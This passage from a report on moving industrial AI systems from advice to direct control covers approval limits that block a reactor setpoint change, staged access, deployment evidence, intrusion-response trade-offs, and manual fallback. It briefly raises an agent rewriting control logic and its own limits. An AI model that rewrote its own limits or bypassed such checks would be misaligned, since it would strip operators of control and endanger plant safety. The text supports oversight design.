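Ghanem's evaluation was entirely simulated. It modelled a manufacturer with 120 employees and 12 PLCs, and covered 1,000 attack episodes.

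| Strategy | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to detection | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed defences | 24.7% | 196 min | 9 |
| Stronger fixed defences | 13.1% | 134 min | 13 |
| Simple threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 min | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 min | 11 |

These results reflect well on the model's choices, but they aren't evidence for the safety check, because all four strategies obeyed the same safety constraints. Ghanem recommends counting violations of those constraints but reports no count. The simulation also assumed reliable data from important computers and training on realistic attacks, which a real plant might not have.

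### When a limit refuses the right action

Every limit will sometimes block something useful. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents attempted 131 writes and the final check refused 69. Sixteen of those refusals happened because someone had changed a part of the record that the agent hadn't read. The approval was tied to the whole record, so any edit cancelled it. In another test, tying approvals only to relevant facts allowed all nine harmless cases and refused all six harmful ones, whereas a broader rule refused all 15.

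Sensor readings in a plant change every second, so an approval tied to a coolant flow of exactly 45 m³ an hour would expire almost immediately. A minimum of 40 m³ an hour lets the reading vary without making the condition meaningless.

How strict a limit should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of carrying out a harmful action and R the cost of refusing a good one. Refusing is cheaper on average when:

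p > R / (R + H)

Suppose that refusing a good temperature increase costs $20,000 in lost yield and carrying out a harmful one costs $5 million. The software should then refuse if the chance of harm is above about 0.4%. An unnecessary emergency cut in the feed, by contrast, loses $20,000, while wrongly refusing a necessary one could cost $5 million, so the software should refuse only if the cut is more than 99.6% likely to be unnecessary. These figures are invented, and real plants rarely know the probabilities precisely, but the difference is large enough to justify separate rules for the two actions.

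A general rule that software should always allow moves towards safety wouldn't work, because the safe direction isn't always obvious, as with lowering the reactor's temperature. As a related precaution, Ghanem's safety check prevents the system from restricting commands while staff are recovering from a safety-critical event.

### The refused change to 184 °C

At 1:25 the laboratory passes the sample, and the AI system sends a command to raise the setpoint to 184 °C. The supervisor's approval is still valid, the command matches it, and nobody has cancelled the work. But the approval requires a flow of 40 m³ an hour and the flow is 31, so the final check blocks the change. The setpoint stays at 174 °C, and the operator's screen shows the reason.

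After the refusal, the cooling still needs repair. The reaction is still giving off heat, and with less coolant the temperature may rise above 174 °C even though the setpoint hasn't changed. The operator can cut the feed without anyone's approval. If the temperature reaches 195 °C anyway, the safety instrumented system will shut the reactor down. It would do the same if the flow sensor had stuck at 45 m³ and the final check had wrongly accepted 184 °C, because it uses its own temperature sensor.

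By 1:40 the flow is back to 45 m³ an hour, but twenty minutes of poor cooling may have changed the reactor's contents, so the software should have cancelled the approval when the flow first dropped. A program that checked only the current reading would find every condition met and could raise the reactor to 184 °C. The supervisor can check the batch and approve 184 °C again, or let it finish at 174 °C and accept the lower yield.

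## Moving a system from advice to direct control

The reactor's AI system could write any temperature between 0 and 250 °C from the day the plant installed it. A more careful plant would have started with read-only access and widened it as evidence built up. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes a similar progression from monitoring to recommendations to autonomous action. Krans and Idzikowski, who both work for ACS, an engineering company that builds control systems, expect it to be slow.

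For the reactor, there could be four stages:

| Stage | New access | Evidence needed first | Who decides | Reasons to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sensor data that the plant exports | The plant knows who will store and use the data | Plant manager and security team | The vendor misuses the data, or the export slows the control network |
| Advice | Recommendations on the operator's screen | Accurate predictions for past batches that weren't in the training data | Production manager | Frequent false alarms or falling accuracy |
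| Approved writes | One setpoint, after a person confirms each value | Months of advice compared with results, and tests on real controller hardware | Production manager, after an engineering review | A write that nobody confirmed, or supervisors who no longer check |
| Direct control within limits | Any setpoint from 169 to 178 °C without confirmation | A record that includes faults, and a rehearsed return to ordinary control | Plant manager, after a process-safety review | Repeated attempts to exceed the limits, a changed model or recipe, or operators who can't take over |

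The move to direct control is the biggest change because nobody checks each value before it takes effect. Krans and Idzikowski's final stage goes further: an agent rewrites control logic, and potentially its own limits, in real time. They treat this as a long-term prospect and expect human oversight to continue in high-risk settings, because models that work well in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

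### How much evidence is enough

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that aren't in production, and only then in the plant. Krans and Idzikowski suggest a digital twin, a software model of the plant, where an agent can try changes and engineers can review its log. But a twin built from data on ordinary batches may not accurately predict what happens when the coolant fails.

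The plant should also decide in advance what result would justify more access. In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, an AI system that predicts generator failures must give 30 days' warning and reduce downtime by 25%, with few false alarms. Fixed targets make it harder to call a disappointing trial a success.

A record of approvals is weak evidence, since people approve most requests. Comparing each recommendation with what happened to the batch gives better evidence, but the record still has to be long. If a system makes n independent recommendations and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 harmless recommendations, that upper limit is about 1%. At that rate, a system that makes a hundred changes a night could make one harmful change a night on average, although keeping its changes within a narrow range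 would limit the damage.

### Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant

The best-known system to move from advice to direct control manages cooling in Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind reported that a system recommending cooling settings had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In August 2018, they announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Operators had suggested the change because they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

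Every five minutes, the newer system read thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence. Software checked each choice against limits that the operators had set, and the local control system then checked it again. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return the cooling to the site's ordinary rules. Google reported energy savings of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months.

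The 40% was a best result and the 30% an average, and Google had deliberately kept the newer system within a narrower range of settings, so the figures don't show that advice saved more energy than direct control. Google built and operated the system, so its account is first-hand, but the company also had an interest in presenting the results well.

The control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested direct control in a setting closer to the fictional reactor. In early 2022, their AI controller ran part of a distillation process in a Japanese plant for 35 consecutive days. It adjusted valves that operators had been setting by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't manage the task. The controller had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

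Thirty-five days without a failure is compatible with a constant failure chance of up to about 8% a day, or roughly one failure every 12 days, so the longer record is more informative. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after about a year of use. It reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. The figures come from the companies involved, with no independent measurement.

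When the AI system is switched off, Google's cooling returns to conventional automation, while the distillation process returns to manual control by its operators. The longer the AI controller has been running, the less practice those operators will have had.

### Deployments since 2025

In late 2025 Yokogawa announced that the Saudi oil company Aramco was using several Yokogawa AI controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, where they help remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa reported 10 to 15% lower use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% lower use of electricity. It calls the controllers "AI agents", but they learned by trial and error and aren't built on language models. Yokogawa sells the technology, so the reported savings need the same caution as the ones from Japan.

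Published examples of language-model agents with write access are closer to research than to routine industrial use. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* can change setpoints on commercial air-handling machines, but only in a test installation. Microsoft's agents repair faults in a working cloud network, but they make changes through pre-written playbooks.

Industry accounts differ on how far direct control has spread. Krans and Idzikowski wrote in July 2026 that most industrial deployments of agents were still at the monitoring stage, with people making the decisions. Two months later, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) described manufacturers, power grids and data centres as moving AI into the control loop. Lee also wrote that some early adopters were exploring AI agents in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms.

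Both could be right if there are only a few early adopters. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, names no sites and gives no results. The public evidence for AI systems with direct control therefore comes mainly from a few conventional optimisation tasks, with results reported by the companies that built the systems.

Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are trying AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how the tools may interact with critical systems. If an engineer starts pasting an assistant's values into the control software, a plant could reach the approved-writes stage without anyone having decided to move it there.

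### When both acting and waiting can stop the process

An optimiser can usually leave the setpoint alone when it's unsure, but a system that defends a plant against intruders may have no such safe option. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a program trained to respond to intrusions on a software replica of an industrial network. The replica had two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. The intruder starts on the business network, breaks into an operator screen or the workstation, learns how that machine controls the PLCs, and then tampers with a tank.

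The program can detect the intruder only indirectly, through six counts of network traffic that it receives every 30 seconds. These counts also include the plant's normal activity. The program can then do nothing, reset one supervisory machine, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its network address and login credentials, which removes the intruder's access but can briefly interrupt production. The intruder may disrupt the tanks if the program waits, but an unnecessary reset may disrupt them too.

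To train the program, Le and Stadler recorded traffic from 40,000 of these 30-second periods, about 14 days in total. They estimated that they would need about 100 million observations to measure how traffic depends on the full state of the network and the defender's actions, so they modelled only how it depends on what the attacker is doing. The program learned to keep the total cost low by practising in a faster simulation based on these measurements.

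| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory machine | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned to control the PLCs from it | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per period |
| Program resets a supervisory machine | 2 |
| Program resets a tank's process | 3 |
| Program resets everything | 12 |

The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them after each set of counts. Le and Stadler tested it on the replica against three kinds of attacker. One went straight for the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided machines that the program had recently reset. They ran the program against each attacker 20 times, for 50 minutes each time.

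The system had lower costs than two versions that used only recent traffic counts, and came close to matching a program that was given the attacker's every move. It also beat a simple threshold rule in the simulation. It performed worse on the replica than in the simulation, as Le and Stadler expected.

This is good evidence that a program can infer an intruder's progress from limited data, but it doesn't justify giving the program access to a real plant. Le and Stadler didn't test other networks or types of attack, and their model assumes that resets work instantly. They haven't yet included operational safety, which would restrict when the program may reset a process. The best version also relies on a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, and a real intruder may behave differently.

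The program's choices also depend heavily on the costs in the table. If a tank's process has probability p of being corrupted, waiting one period costs 10p on average and resetting costs 3, so resetting is cheaper when p is above 30%. If a reset would ruin a reactor batch and the plant put that cost at 50, waiting would be cheaper over one period even if the corruption were certain. Someone who understands the process therefore has to set these costs before the program gets permission to reset anything.

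### Should a person confirm every action?

CISA and ASD's ACSC favour human involvement partly because operators have information about the situation that the AI system doesn't. Taking part in decisions also keeps operators in practice for emergencies.

The argument against requiring an engineer's approval is that some decisions can't wait. Speed matters most when the automatic action costs little. If an engineer takes five minutes to answer a request from Le and Stadler's program, ten periods will pass. A corrupted tank costs 100 over that time and resetting its process costs 3, so it's cheaper to reset at once if the probability of corruption is above 3%. But if resetting a reactor's process cost 500, waiting would be cheaper even if the intrusion were certain, provided the engineer then had a less disruptive way to stop it.

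Requiring a person to confirm every control action would go far beyond current practice. Plants already let ordinary controllers move valves without confirmation, because those controllers run fixed, tested programs. The disagreement is over which other programs should be trusted to do the same.

A process that is too fast for a person may also be too fast for an AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and that cloud connections can add delays. Krans and Idzikowski suggest running time-sensitive agents close to the equipment, which reduces the delay but can cost more. For the reactor's fastest hazards, an interlock or the safety instrumented system is a better choice than a person or an AI model.

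A sensible division for the reactor leaves split-second responses to conventional controls, routine setpoint changes to the AI system, and rare, hard-to-undo changes to people. The intrusion program could reset a spare operator screen by itself but need a person's approval before changing the reactor's process. It could also start at the advice stage. Pogorelec suggests displaying the probability that an intruder has broken into each machine, and a plant could build that display without letting any program act on the probabilities.

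### Withdrawing direct control

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's output falls below a performance or safety limit. They also warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the process no longer resembles the data the model was trained on. A new raw material in the reactor could cause drift even if the software has no fault.

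How much access the plant withdraws should depend on the reason. If the system's predictions of reactor yield slowly get worse, the plant can move it back to approved writes and keep collecting evidence. If someone has broken into the system's account, it should lose all write access at once, even if its recent decisions look good. In either case, direct control shouldn't return automatically after a few normal readings. The plant should first find out what went wrong and approve the wider access again.

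Withdrawing access works only if something else can take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to make sure their safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. Before it allows direct control, the plant should rehearse the handover to the reactor's ordinary controller and operator, including when the system is partway through a change to the feed or cooling.

A plant may also lose an AI system without choosing to. Lee warns that an AI vendor or its data could disappear overnight if the AI market collapses, and advises plants to stay able to run without the system. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection, and agreeing with them on the conditions under which the operator can switch off AI features.

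### How long could plants run by hand?

A widely repeated figure suggests that manual control is a weak fallback. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites the figure from a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition. The coalition took it from the SANS survey, so its report isn't separate evidence.

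*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports results from a SANS survey of 696 industrial security professionals. The survey defined manual mode as keeping critical processes running safely when the central SCADA or DCS is unavailable. Fifteen percent said they could do this for over two days, 34% thought they could partly manage it and 40% didn't know, leaving 11% for other answers. The 15% figure therefore doesn't mean that 85% of plants would fail.

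Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. Those that do benefit from worrying results, although that doesn't make the answers wrong. The answers are also self-assessments, and some respondents may know more about network security than about running the process.

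The question sets a stricter test than most plants would face after switching off an AI system. If the reactor's optimiser fails, the distributed control system still works and the operator still has a screen. The 15% figure matters more if an attack also disables the central controls, or if an AI system has replaced them. A plant that can't keep producing by hand may still be able to shut down safely, which the figure doesn't measure.

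There is no clear trend over time. The previous edition, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), has no 48-hour figure. It reports that about a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems, while 16% never formally tested their plans for keeping those systems running. The SANS Institute reported that in 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. An organisation could have such a plan and still be unable to follow it for two days, so the fall from 56% to 15% isn't evidence that plants have got worse.

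The 2026 survey also found a gap between security leaders and practitioners, although the leaders were a smaller, separate group who answered a different question. Every leader who answered expected production to continue if attackers compromised the whole business network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Few had tested these assumptions thoroughly. Only 58% of their practice exercises required plant managers or frontline engineers and operators to take part, while 83% required business IT security staff.

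### Keeping people able to take over

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The concern is reasonable, especially at a plant where AI has replaced manual work, but neither the SANS survey nor the published deployments measure how quickly those skills fade. The agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

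The plant may also have very few people with this knowledge. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations in the 2026 survey said losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. If only one experienced operator can run the reactor by hand, the plant has no manual fallback on that person's days off.

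SANS recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Among organisations that test annually and fully include industrial systems in their recovery planning, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. That doesn't prove testing speeds up recovery, because organisations that test may also have more money and staff.

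Once a month, the reactor's managers could return the AI system to advice mode for a shift, hide its recommendations and have the operator choose the setpoints. They could rotate the exercise among operators and compare the yield and number of alarms with those of ordinary shifts. If some operators can no longer run a batch safely without the AI system, the plant should return the system to approved writes while they retrain.
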